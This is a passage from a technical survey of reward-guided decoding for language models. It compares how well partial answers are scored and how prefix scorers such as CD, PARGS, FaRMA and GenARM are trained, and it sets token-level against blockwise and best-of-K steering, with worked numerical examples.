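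A more direct test scores many answers twice, once partway through and once at the end, and checks whether the two scores agree. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the share of pairs of answers that both scores rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

Qiu and colleagues ran this test on answers to a single prompt from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing language models. They used the LLaMA-7B reward model that the ARGS project published, and scored the first third of each answer, which could be up to 192 tokens long. These scores had "barely any correlation" with the final reward. The researchers also plotted the score after every token for two of the answers, and it fluctuated rapidly.

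Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, found the opposite on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF. Llama-3.1-8B wrote answers of up to 128 tokens, and a DeBERTa reward model with 0.3 billion parameters scored them in blocks of 32. The Pearson correlation between the partial and final rewards was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the share of pairs ranked in the same order as by the final reward rose from 71 to 92 per cent, ignoring ties.

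Two other studies support the use of partial scores. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) reports positive correlations between partial and final scores on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts, with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model built on Mistral-7B. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports that a Llama-2-7B reward model stays accurate on incomplete text from UltraFeedback if the text stops at a suitable place. The method uses the frozen model's uncertainty to find these places, on the assumption that the next word is hard to predict just after a unit of meaning ends.

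Qiu and colleagues also tested that idea, using entropy to measure uncertainty and ending a segment wherever it exceeded 3. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and, in natural logarithms, about 3 when 20 tokens are equally likely. Rewards for prefixes that stopped at these points correlated slightly better with the final reward than rewards for prefixes cut exactly one third of the way through, but the correlation was still very weak.

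The "final reward" in these correlations is the same reward model's score for the finished text. A high correlation therefore means that the model agrees with itself, and says nothing about whether people would agree with it. Rashid and colleagues did ask people. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts and divided them into four groups of ten. They cut three groups to 25, 50 and 75 per cent of their length and left the fourth complete. Two judges picked the more promising text in each pair, or called a tie. After dropping the ties, Rashid and colleagues compared these choices with the ranking by a reward model trained on finished answers:

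| Share of the summary shown | Agreement between judges and reward model |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 80 per cent |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the reward model seems to have been useless until the summary was complete. But with about ten pairs in each group, chance could easily produce 50 per cent in one group and 80 per cent in another. The judges also had to predict how an unfinished summary would turn out, and some of the disagreement may come from their mistakes.

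A further experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how poor prefix scores weaken results. Their method grows several partial answers at once and drops the weak ones as it goes. When an ordinary reward model scored the partial answers, GPT-4 preferred the result to plain best-of-128 between 51 and 53 per cent of the time, depending on the length limit, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With a scorer derived from a DPO-tuned model, the figure was 64 per cent at a limit of 192 tokens and 62 per cent at 384. The advantage disappeared at 768 tokens, where the DPO-based scorer reached 51 per cent and the reward model 53 per cent.

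### What could explain the disagreement

Prefix length explains part of the pattern. A longer prefix contains more of the final answer, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also treats longer prefixes as easier to score. After three blocks, Quamar and colleagues' reward model had scored 96 of at most 128 tokens, and any answer that had already ended was complete, so a correlation of 0.97 is close to inevitable. But length cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the first block of 32 tokens was shorter than many of the prefixes that Qiu and colleagues scored and still gave a correlation of 0.51.

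The choice of prompts probably matters more. A decoder only compares continuations of the same prompt, so the useful correlation is the one among answers to a single prompt. Quamar and colleagues do not say whether they computed it for each prompt and averaged, or pooled all the answers. Some HH-RLHF prompts ask for harmful advice and others for everyday help, and answers to one kind may score higher than answers to the other from the first sentence to the last. Pooling would then give a high correlation even if the reward model could not rank two answers to the same prompt. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* computed the correlations prompt by prompt and still found them positive, so pooling is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Qiu and colleagues used a single prompt, which may have been one where the correlation was low.

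The studies also used different reward models, which matched the test prompts to different degrees. Quamar and colleagues took their prompts from HH-RLHF, which was part of the DeBERTa model's training data. Qiu and colleagues applied a reward model trained on HH-RLHF to AlpacaFarm. A reward model may well score prefixes more reliably on the kind of conversation it was trained on, but none of these studies varied only the reward model.

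For ARGS, the most important difference is between scoring blocks and scoring single tokens. Two 32-token blocks can be as different as a refusal and a set of instructions, while the ten candidates in an ARGS step differ only in their last token. Suppose a prefix score equals the correct forecast plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the correct forecasts for different 32-token openings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation between scores and forecasts is 0.51. If changing a single token moves the forecast only a tenth as much, the correlation falls to 0.06, even though the reward model and the size of the error are the same. This calculation is pessimistic because candidates that differ by only one token probably share some of the error, and the shared part cancels when they are compared.

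ARGS relies on ranking candidates that differ by one token, and none of these studies measured that ranking. Quamar and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence for scoring blocks but weak evidence for scoring tokens. The rapid fluctuation that Qiu and colleagues plotted doesn't settle the question either, because it occurs between successive positions in an answer, while ARGS compares alternatives at the same position.

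Even for blocks, the scores are least reliable where they differ most. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance in reward among blocks sampled for the same position fell by nearly 46 per cent from the first block to the second and by more than 75 per cent by the fourth. They conclude that a decoder should sample more candidates early, when the candidates differ more. But a correlation of 0.51 means that a linear fit on the first-block scores explains only about a quarter of the variation in the final reward. Much of the early spread may be error or differences that the rest of the answer erases.

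### A test on translation

Most of the evidence for and against ARGS relies on a reward model or GPT-4 as judge. Rashid and colleagues also ran a test without either as judge. They translated English to German and measured BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference. They used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2b as both the frozen model and the starting point for the reward model. The preference data paired machine translations with human corrections, and the corrected version was the preferred answer.

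All three decoders picked tokens greedily, so they differed only in their scoring:

| Decoder | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 31.7 ± 3.6 |
| ARGS, reward model trained on finished translations | 29.4 ± 3.4 |
| Same procedure, reward model trained on prefixes | 33.2 ± 3.5 |

The results are in the order we would expect from Theorem 1, but the differences are small. ARGS, whose scorer was trained on finished translations, scored 2.3 points below the frozen model, and the decoder with the prefix-trained scorer scored 1.5 points above it. If the ± figures are standard errors, even the 3.8-point gap between the two steered decoders is smaller than its own standard error of about 4.9.

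The paper does not label the figures. Rashid's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), reprints the result and calls them standard deviations. If so, the averages could be more precise than they look, depending on how many measurements went into each. A paired comparison on the same sentences would be more informative than either reading of the figures. The test suggests that a reward model trained on finished text can make a decoder perform worse than it would without steering, but it is too imprecise to establish that.

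## Training a scorer for unfinished text

A reward model trained only on finished answers can give a prefix almost any score, so several groups have trained scorers on prefixes directly. The hard part is choosing the training target, because preference datasets record which of two complete answers people liked better and rarely contain ratings of unfinished ones. Every method therefore has to derive a prefix's target from something else.

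### Regression on the final reward

The simplest target for a prefix is the reward that the finished answer received. Yang and Klein used this idea for attributes in FUDGE, whose classifier learns from the prefixes of labelled texts. Mudgal and colleagues apply it to rewards and call the result CD-FUDGE. The frozen model writes an answer y to a training prompt, a reward model scores it, and the scorer V learns to predict that score from each prefix. Training minimises

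loss = ½ · Σ (V(s_t) − r(y))²,

where s_t is the first t tokens of the answer and the sum runs over all its positions.

The reward of one answer can differ from the true value of its prefixes, because the frozen model could have finished each of them in many other ways. Training with squared error accounts for this, since the prediction that minimizes the average squared error over a set of rewards is their mean. If three completions of "You should gently" earn 1, 0 and −1, the best prediction for that prefix is 0. With enough completions, the scorer that minimizes squared error is the value function.

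Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss equals, on average, the gradient with the true value function as the target. To conclude that training reaches the best scorer, they also assume that the loss has no flat spots above its minimum, which isn't generally true for neural networks. The proof requires the frozen model to have written the training answers. If other writers supplied them, the scorer learns how well those writers tend to finish a text.

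The weakness of this method is that its training targets are noisy. Long prefixes are nearly always unique, so the training data has only one ending for each. If a 200-token answer goes wrong in its last sentence, all 200 prefixes get a low target, including those that end before the mistake, and the scorer can correct for this only by averaging over similar prefixes.

The same regression could estimate the exact weight W(s) if r(y) were replaced by exp(λ · r(y)), because the best prediction would then be the average of the exponentials. But each reward weight λ would need its own scorer, and the estimates would be much noisier. At λ = 2, the target is 403 for an answer with a reward of 3 and 1 for an answer with a reward of 0, so the estimate would depend on whether a rare excellent answer was in the sample.

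### RAD: human labels and a one-directional model

Deng and Raffel also predict a final label from each prefix, but they train on texts that people wrote and rated. For the toxicity experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 2 million comments with ratings between 0 and 1. The model is one-directional, so its output at each position depends only on the text up to that point. One pass through a comment therefore gives a prediction for every prefix, and during decoding the model processes only the newest token.

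For a text of l tokens with label r̂, the loss is

loss = Σ t · (r_t − r̂)² / (l(l + 1)/2),

where r_t is the prediction after t tokens. In a four-token text the positions get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This makes sense because the first word usually reveals little about the final label, and a large penalty there would mostly punish errors that no scorer could avoid.

Dividing by l(l + 1)/2 gives a prefix more weight when the text that contains it is short. Suppose a prefix leads equally often to a toxic comment of 10 tokens, with a label of 1, and a harmless one of 20 tokens, with a label of 0. The unweighted average label is 0.5, but the prediction that minimises this loss is 0.79. A scorer trained this way is therefore biased towards the labels of shorter texts.

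RAD's scorer also predicts how human commenters would continue a text, rather than how the frozen model would. The same small scorer still lowered the toxicity of both GPT-2 Large and the much larger LLaMA models. But toxicity is an easy case because a single word is often enough to identify it. Whether an answer follows an instruction may depend on its last paragraph, and Deng and Raffel leave that kind of task to future work.

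### CD-Q: learning from the next step

Under a correct value function, the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer. Mudgal and colleagues turn this property into a training rule for their second scorer, CD-Q. Its loss is

loss = ½ · Σ (V(s_t) − target_t)²,

where target_t is Σ p(v | s_t) · V(s_t v) if the answer continues and r(y) if it has ended. The scorer computes the target from its own current predictions, but each update treats the target as a fixed number.

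In the wine stain example, if the scorer currently rates "rub", "blot" and "soak" at −1, 1 and 0.5, the target for "You should gently" is 0.5 · (−1) + 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = −0.1. All three words contribute, even though the training answer contains only one of them. CD-FUDGE would use that one answer's reward as the target, so its targets are noisier than CD-Q's.

CD-Q can also learn from answers that the frozen model didn't write, provided a reward model has scored them. It still needs the frozen model during training to supply the next-token probabilities. However, most of its training targets are the scorer's own estimates. Only the target at the last token uses the reward, which affects the scores of earlier tokens over many updates, and any errors the scorer makes spread back in the same way.

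Mudgal and colleagues say both variants provably lead to the solution of their token-level objective, but their own convergence proof covers only CD-FUDGE. For CD-Q, they cite a proof for a modified version of the procedure, while their experiments use the simplest form.

### How accurate the CD scorers are

As a check, Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to judge finished answers. They took 1,500 pairs from HH-RLHF and counted how often each scorer gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred:

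| Scorer | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70.9% | 80.4% |
| CD-FUDGE | 62.9% | 63.2% |
| CD-Q | 63.1% | 62.4% |

The two scorers learned from the reward model's scores, but on held-out pairs they kept only about 60 per cent of its advantage over guessing, which would give 50 per cent accuracy. Finished answers should be the easiest case, because nothing is left to predict and the value function should equal the reward. The test doesn't measure accuracy on prefixes, which a decoder needs. Mudgal and colleagues call a good result here necessary but not sufficient, and they blame the low accuracy on noisy training data. The change of text may also have contributed, since they trained the scorers on Reddit conversations and tested them on HH-RLHF.

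The two scorers did equally well on this test. In another test, where the reward was the length of the answer, CD-Q's predictions for finished answers followed the true length much more closely than CD-FUDGE's. This is consistent with the difference in their training targets.

A weak scorer can't be rescued by a larger reward weight. Suppose two candidate tokens are equally likely under the frozen model, and the scorer always rates one of them a point higher, though not always the better one. The chance that the decoder writes the better token is then:

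| How often the scorer favours the better token | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 73% | 95% |
| 71 per cent | 60% | 69% |
| 63 per cent | 56% | 62% |

The KL divergence from the frozen model is 0.11 per token at λ = 1 and 0.50 at λ = 3, regardless of the scorer's accuracy. With the weakest scorer, raising λ from 1 to 3 makes the decoder pick the better token 6 percentage points more often, but moves the text more than four times as far from what the frozen model would write. The 6-point gain is likely optimistic, because the accuracies in the table come from whole answers and scorers probably do worse on candidates that differ by one token. In the HH-RLHF experiments, steering token by token with CD's scorers brought little improvement.

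### PARGS: pairs of prefixes with inherited labels

Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry loss but apply it to prefixes. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, PARGS assumes that the first i tokens of y⁺ are also better than the first i tokens of y⁻. For each length i, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(first i tokens of y⁺) − r(first i tokens of y⁻)).

The training data are ordinary preference pairs cut at random points, and the frozen model is not used in training. An experiment on Reddit summaries varied the number of cut pairs. The average reward was 1.64 with as many cut pairs as full pairs, 2.32 with 1.5 times as many, and 2.23 with three times as many (standard errors were about 0.2). Most of the benefit therefore came from the first increase. Training with 1.5 times as many cut pairs took about an hour and a half on four graphics cards.

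A prefix can inherit the wrong label from its full answer. If a rejected answer begins "Blot the stain with a clean cloth" and ends by recommending a harmful mixture of cleaning products, PARGS would use the good opening as an example of a bad prefix. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people find unfinished texts hard to compare, and offer a weaker interpretation of the label as a forecast of which full answer will be preferred. Their Lemma 2 states that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, σ(r(s) − r(s′)) equals the probability that the answer continuing s is preferred to the answer continuing s′.

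Flexibility alone can't guarantee this. For example, three openings might each have three equally common endings, with rewards of 20, 40 and 90 for the first opening, 10, 60 and 80 for the second, and 30, 50 and 70 for the third. With gaps this large, the ending with the higher reward is almost always preferred. An ending of the first opening has a higher reward than an ending of the second in 5 of 9 pairings, the second has a higher reward than the third in 5 of 9, and the third has a higher reward than the first in 5 of 9. No single score per opening can match all three preferences, so the scorer can't fit the data exactly. The lemma holds only when the data fit the Bradley-Terry model for prefixes as well as for whole answers.

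PARGS steers in the usual way, giving token v a probability proportional to p(v | s) · exp(λ · r(sv)). In Theorem 3, Rashid and colleagues work out how this relates to the distribution that PPO aims at. Imagine a PPO run in which every answer stops after i tokens and the scorer's rating of those tokens is the reward. Its best policy is

π_i(s) = p(s) · exp(λ · r(s)) / Z_i,

and there is a different one for every length i. The theorem shows that PARGS's probability for token v is proportional to π_i(sv) / π_{i−1}(s), a ratio of two different policies. The conditional probability under a single policy would have π_i both above and below the line.

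The lower term doesn't depend on v, so it cancels when the decoder normalizes the probabilities, leaving exactly the next-token distribution of π_i. PARGS therefore chooses the tenth token as if the answer would end after ten tokens, and the eleventh as if it would end after eleven. These steps would all follow a single policy only if exp(λ · r(s)) equalled the frozen model's average of exp(λ · r(sv)) over v, up to a constant factor for each position, and PARGS's training doesn't enforce this.

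Rashid and colleagues argue that none of these policies is necessarily better than the others, because they differ only in the length of text they consider. But readers see only the whole answer, which is a reason to prefer the full-length policy. Their practical argument is stronger, since exact sampling from that policy is intractable and PARGS at least gives every prefix a score determined by the training data.

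### FaRMA: scoring a prefix by its best continuation

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, criticise both PARGS and CD for scoring a prefix by its typical endings. Their scorer, FaRMA, gives a prefix the reward of its best possible ending. Training alternates between two losses:

loss (a) = the Bradley-Terry loss, on pairs of complete answers;

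loss (b) = ½ · (V(s) − max V(sv))², on prefixes of preferred answers, with the maximum taken over every token v.

Loss (b) trains the score of a prefix to match the highest score among the prefixes one token longer, so the reward learned from (a) at the end of an answer spreads back to the beginning. Loss (b) itself contains no information about preferences. Computing the maximum is practical because the network scores every possible next token in a single call.

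The counterexample to PARGS uses a dataset of three comparisons. The best answer beats a middling one, and the middling one beats two poor ones. The best answer and the two poor ones share an opening, and the middling answer has a different one. The shared opening therefore wins one comparison and loses two, even though it can lead to the best answer. PARGS learns a preference probability of 1/3 for the shared opening, and at λ = 1 halves the frozen model's odds of choosing it over the other. More data in the same proportions would not change this.

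In the counterexample to CD, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6, each with probability 0.5 under the frozen model, and another always leads to 4. CD's value function gives the first prefix 0 and the second 4, so the decoder favours the second and tends to miss the answer with reward 6. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the value of a prefix shouldn't depend on the frozen model, since the method is meant to improve that model.

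If the frozen model really does finish the answer alone, 0 is the right value for the first prefix, and choosing the certain 4 is sensible. If steering continues, the soft value applies instead. At λ = 1 it is log((e⁶ + e⁻⁶)/2) = 5.3 for the first prefix, above the 4 of the second, so the order reverses. The order depends on the reward weight:

| λ | Soft value of the prefix that leads to 6 or −6 |
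|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.34 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.8 |
| very large | 6 |

The exact rule approaches CD's value function as λ becomes very small and FaRMA's as λ becomes very large. When λ is below about 0.34, it ranks the certain 4 higher, as CD does. The counterexample therefore shows that CD undervalues risky prefixes when steering is strong. The right value of a prefix still depends on the frozen model, because the objective penalizes departing from that model.

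With an exact value function, CD's expected final reward never falls below the frozen model's, because each step moves probability towards tokens with above-average values. This holds in the counterexample too, where CD gets a reward of 4 instead of 6, but the frozen model would average 2 if it began with the two prefixes equally often.

FaRMA's rule fails in the opposite case. Suppose a prefix leads to a reward of 6 once in a thousand times and to −6 otherwise. FaRMA scores it 6 and ranks it above a prefix that always leads to 4. At λ = 1 its soft value is −0.9, because reaching the good ending adds about 6.9 to the KL divergence, for only 2 points more reward than the other prefix. A decoder that follows FaRMA's scores tends to favour text that is very improbable under the frozen model, which is more likely to be incoherent.

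The maximum is also sensitive to errors. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and most never follow a given prefix in the training data. If the scores had the same random errors as in the ten-candidate ARGS example, the highest of 50,000 equally good tokens would score about 4 points too high, and loss (b) would pass that error back to earlier prefixes.

Rashid and colleagues prove that FaRMA scores a prefix of the best answer at least as high as any other prefix, but the proof rules out these errors by assuming unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. The "best" answer is the one with the highest reward among all possible strings of tokens. With a learned reward model, that string's high reward may well come from the model's mistakes.

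### GenARM: the reward as a sum of token terms

Xu and colleagues avoid the question of how to divide a reward between tokens by choosing a reward that divides naturally. In GenARM the scorer has the form of a language model q, and the reward of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that q gives it:

r(y) = Σ log q(v_t | s_{t−1}), where v_t is the token at position t and s_{t−1} is the text before it.

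The scorer is trained on complete answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, with the reward difference multiplied by a constant that Xu and colleagues set to 0.05 for HH-RLHF. Training doesn't require the frozen model. During decoding, the probability of a token v is proportional to p(v | s) · q(v | s)^λ, where p is the frozen model's probability and q is the scorer's.

Xu and colleagues prove that restricting a reward to log-probabilities doesn't exclude any preferences. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best distribution over answers. We can therefore subtract log Σ exp(r(z)) from any reward r, where the sum runs over all possible answers z and is finite if their length is limited. The exponentials of the new rewards add up to 1, so the new reward is the logarithm of a probability distribution. Any distribution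 over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so the new reward is a sum of next-token log-probabilities. Xu and colleagues also prove that each set of equivalent rewards contains only one of this form. Unlike an ordinary reward model, GenARM therefore leaves no freedom in how to divide the reward between tokens, at least with unlimited data.

The proof applies only to whole answers. Sampling token by token from p · q^λ generally gives a different distribution from the whole-answer formula. Suppose the frozen model begins with token C or token D with equal probability. Three equally likely answers begin with C, only one begins with D, and all four have the same reward. The whole-answer formula then leaves the frozen model unchanged. But the only q that represents equal rewards gives each answer a probability of 0.25, so it gives C 0.75 and D 0.25. At λ = 1 the decoder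 begins with C 75 per cent of the time instead of 50.

The error arises because q counts every possible ending equally, while the exact weight counts endings in proportion to their probability under the frozen model. Xu and colleagues mention that log q can be read as an advantage function, which rates a token by its effect on all later steps. That reading comes from a problem that rewards both a high return and varied text, and doesn't include the frozen model.

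In GenARM's main experiment, the scorer starts as a copy of the LLaMA-7B SFT model that it later steers, and λ is 1. Before training, q therefore equals p, and the decoder samples in proportion to p², which is equivalent to sampling from the frozen model at a temperature of 0.5. Even an untrained scorer would make the text more predictable, so some of GenARM's effect may come from this. Comparing GenARM with the frozen model at a lower temperature would help to separate this effect from what the scorer learns.

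GenARM gives plausible scores to individual words. After training on harmlessness data, it gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in one answer and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel" in another. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 rated GenARM's answers better than those of ARGS, which used the same frozen model, 65 per cent of the time and worse 26 per cent of the time. Training the scorer took only about 4 per cent longer than training an ordinary reward model of the same size.

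### LLMdoctor: rewards for selected tokens

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *LLMdoctor* that GenARM spreads one judgement of a whole answer over all its tokens, so words like "and" or "the" can get high rewards. They prompt the frozen model once to be helpful and once to leave out critical information, and compare the probabilities it gives each token of an answer in the preference data under the two prompts. Tokens with a large difference are treated as important and get a positive reward in preferred answers and a negative one in rejected answers. The rest get zero. They train a smaller model on these rewards and combine its probabilities with the frozen model's, as in GenARM.

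GPT-4o preferred LLMdoctor to GenARM on 58.5 per cent of HH-RLHF prompts and preferred GenARM on 34.3 per cent. Removing the threshold, so that every token received a reward, lowered LLMdoctor's score against a common opponent from 61.0 to 56.6 (wins plus half of ties). This drop supports the idea that many tokens should have no reward.

However, the method still labels each token according to the whole answer, and its measure of importance ignores which of the two versions gives the token a higher probability. If "blot" appears in a rejected answer and the helpful version gives it a much higher probability than the unhelpful one does, "blot" gets a strongly negative reward.

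Shen and colleagues also prove that with a very large λ, the decoder always chooses the token the scorer rates highest, so a small scorer limits a large frozen model. They present this as a flaw of earlier methods, but it also applies to LLMdoctor, which uses the same decoding rule. At moderate λ, the frozen model still contributes, and the proof doesn't show that the combination is limited to the scorer's ability.

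### The scoring rules compared

In the earlier example, token A led to a reward of +2 or −2 and token B always led to 0.5. The same example shows how far the rules differ even when every scorer has learned its target perfectly. Here λ is 2, and the figures for PARGS assume training on pairs of the frozen model's own answers.

| Rule | Chance of A | Average reward | Average reward minus KL penalty |
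|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer solution | 91% | 1.86 | 1.35 |
| CD | 27% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| PARGS | 39% | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| FaRMA | 95% | 1.93 | 1.35 |
| GenARM | 95% | 1.93 | 1.35 |

PARGS does slightly better than CD because it counts how often one opening beats another and largely ignores the margin, which reduces the effect of the −2. FaRMA and GenARM slightly overshoot the exact solution. The example favors them because the good ending after A is common. With the once-in-a-thousand ending, FaRMA loses its advantage.

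Experiments add the scorers' errors. The researchers behind PARGS and FaRMA compared the methods on several tasks, using a separate reward model trained on finished answers as judge. These are the average rewards, and only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Task and frozen model | Unsteered | ARGS | CD | PARGS | FaRMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2-large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 2.36 | not tested |
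| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −1.08 | −0.88 | not tested |
| UltraFeedback instructions, Zephyr-7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Reddit summaries, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.63 | 1.80 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but most of the gaps are small relative to the standard errors, which are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The methods differ clearly only on summaries. On the Llama-2-7B dialogues, the PARGS paper's significance test showed no reliable difference between PARGS and either ARGS or CD. FaRMA's lead over PARGS is about two standard errors on summaries and well within the standard error on dialogue.

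CD comes last among the steered methods in all five rows, even behind ARGS, whose scorer never trained on prefixes. Noisy training targets are one likely reason. Weak steering may be another. A value function averages over many possible endings, so its scores usually differ less between candidates than an ordinary reward model's, and the same λ has less effect. A comparison that doesn't tune λ separately for each method will therefore understate CD's performance.

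The judge in these tests was trained on the same kind of preference pairs as the PARGS and FaRMA scorers, which could favour those two methods. Rashid and colleagues also asked six people to rate answers to UltraFeedback prompts without knowing which method had produced them. PARGS was compared with ARGS and CD in 20 evaluations each. It won 9, tied 10 and lost 1 against ARGS, and won 10, tied 4 and lost 6 against CD. The margin over CD could easily be due to chance.

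## Steering by token, by block or by whole answer

A builder also has to decide how often to use the scorer. Chittepu and colleagues sort existing methods into two families. Token-level methods, such as ARGS and PARGS, adjust the probabilities before every token. Sequence-level methods let the frozen model finish several answers and then pick one. Blockwise methods fall in between, choosing every few dozen tokens. Steering each token gives the finest control, but scores are noisiest when candidates differ by a single token. Choosing among finished answers needs only the kind of score that reward models learn to give, but it can't correct an answer that starts badly.

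### Best-of-K: choosing among finished answers

Best-of-K draws K complete answers from the frozen model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. K sets the strength of the steering, as there is no reward weight, and the method does not change the next-token probabilities.

To see how far this moves the text, rank all possible answers to a prompt by reward, and let u be the share of the frozen model's answers that score lower than a given one. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. For the best of K samples to land at u, one of the K must land there and the other K − 1 must score lower. Best-of-K therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by K · u^(K−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-K returns gives

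KL divergence = log K − (K − 1)/K.

The formula is exact when no two answers tie and an upper bound otherwise. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also gives the probability that the chosen answer has a higher reward than a new answer from the frozen model. The K candidates and the new answer are all equally likely to have the highest reward, so this probability is K/(K + 1).

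| K | KL bound | Chance of beating one fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 86% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 50 | 2.93 | 98% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99% |

According to the BoNBoN paper, the best possible win rate at the same divergence is less than 1 percentage point above best-of-K's at K = 2, and the gap shrinks as K grows. A win means a higher score from the reward model, so this result concerns how efficiently best-of-K raises the reward, not whether the reward is right.

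The factor K · u^(K−1) is never larger than K, which limits how often best-of-K can return incoherent text. If the frozen model writes garbled answers once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model gives garbled answers its highest score. Token-level steering has no such limit, because scoring errors can multiply a token's odds many times at one position and again at the next.

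Best-of-K is also insensitive to small changes in K. Raising K from 16 to 17 changes the output only if the new sample scores highest, which happens one time in 17. By contrast, a greedy token-level decoder can switch to a different answer when λ changes by 0.01.

Stronger steering quickly requires many more complete answers, however. The divergence grows roughly as log K − 1, where K is the number of answers, so a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000.

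### Choosing block by block

Mudgal and colleagues proposed blockwise best-of-K to get similar rewards from far fewer samples. The decoder draws K continuations of M tokens from the frozen model, rates each with a prefix scorer and keeps the best. It repeats this from the longer prefix until it keeps a block that ends the answer. With M = 32, for example, it might choose among several versions of the first two sentences about the wine stain before continuing.

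Each block adds its own divergence, so for an answer of L tokens Mudgal and colleagues use the bound

KL divergence ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) · ⌈L/M⌉,

where ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks, rounded up. A 96-token answer has three blocks of 32, so with K = 6 the bound is 3 × 0.96 = 2.88. That is almost the 2.93 of best-of-50, but the decoder writes 576 tokens instead of 4,800. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the procedure to beam search and explains the saving by the number of complete answers that the repeated choices effectively cover. Here there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sequences of choices.

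The bound holds for any scorer, even a poor one. Each block can multiply a text's probability by up to K, so the cap on improbable text is weaker than for best-of-K. In the example, a garbled answer can become at most 216 times as likely. Halving the block length to 16 doubles the KL bound to 5.75, and blocks of 8 raise it to 11.5, which is above the level at which Mudgal and colleagues expect overfitting.

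### The CD experiments on block length

Mudgal and colleagues compared the three options on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023. They first used answer length as the reward, because it is easy to measure and free of noise. Blocks scored by CD-Q with K = 6 gave nearly the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Blocks scored by CD-FUDGE did much worse, which the researchers attribute to its noisier length predictions. So a noisy scorer can still hurt a decoder that chooses between whole blocks.

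The second test used a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared the steered answers with unsteered ones. Token-level steering helped little. Block-level steering substantially improved the answers with either scorer, but at equal divergence it did not match best-of-K with either one. It also did worse than best-of-K in the third test, on summaries of Reddit posts. The prefix scorers probably account for much of this difference, since they were less accurate than the reward model even on finished answers.

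When Mudgal and colleagues varied the block length on the second task, shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same divergence. They tested no blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-K would disappear. Part of the pattern may arise because they used an upper bound on the divergence for blocks instead of the actual value. The bound is loose when several samples are identical, which is common in very short blocks. For example, if the frozen model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, and the scorer prefers the second, best-of-6 on this single token has a divergence of 0.25, but the bound is 0.96.

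### Why noise hurts short units most

Scoring errors would produce the same pattern even with an exact measure of divergence. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the correct forecasts for different 32-token blocks have a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the scorer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If every token contributes equally and independently to the forecast, the choice of a single token moves it by only 0.11. We can then compare choosing once among six blocks with choosing among six tokens at each of the 32 positions:

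| | Expected gain, perfect scorer | Expected gain, noisy scorer | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among six blocks | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 32 choices among six tokens | 4.30 | 0.45 | 30.7 |

With a perfect scorer, the frequent choices yield more reward. With the noisy one, they lose about nine tenths of their gain, while the single choice among blocks loses about half. The token-level decoder then gets nearly the same reward as the blockwise one, but its text may be much further from what the frozen model would write. The calculation again leaves out errors that the candidates share, so the real disadvantage of token-level steering is probably smaller.

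Longer units also reduce the error that arises because CD's value function ignores later steering. In the example with tokens A and B, CD's rule gets an average reward of at most about 1.04. Best-of-4 chooses after the endings are generated and gets 1.52, with a divergence of 0.52.

### Spending more samples on the opening

Blockwise best-of-K draws the same number of samples for every block, although rewards differ most between early blocks. Adaptive Blockwise Search, by Quamar and colleagues, varies the number of samples per block while keeping the total fixed. For example, the four-block schedules [3, 3, 3, 3] and [6, 3, 2, 1] both generate 12 blocks of text, but the second samples twice as many openings. The block bounds sum to 1.73 for the first schedule and 1.58 for the second, so sampling more openings needn't move the text further from the frozen model.

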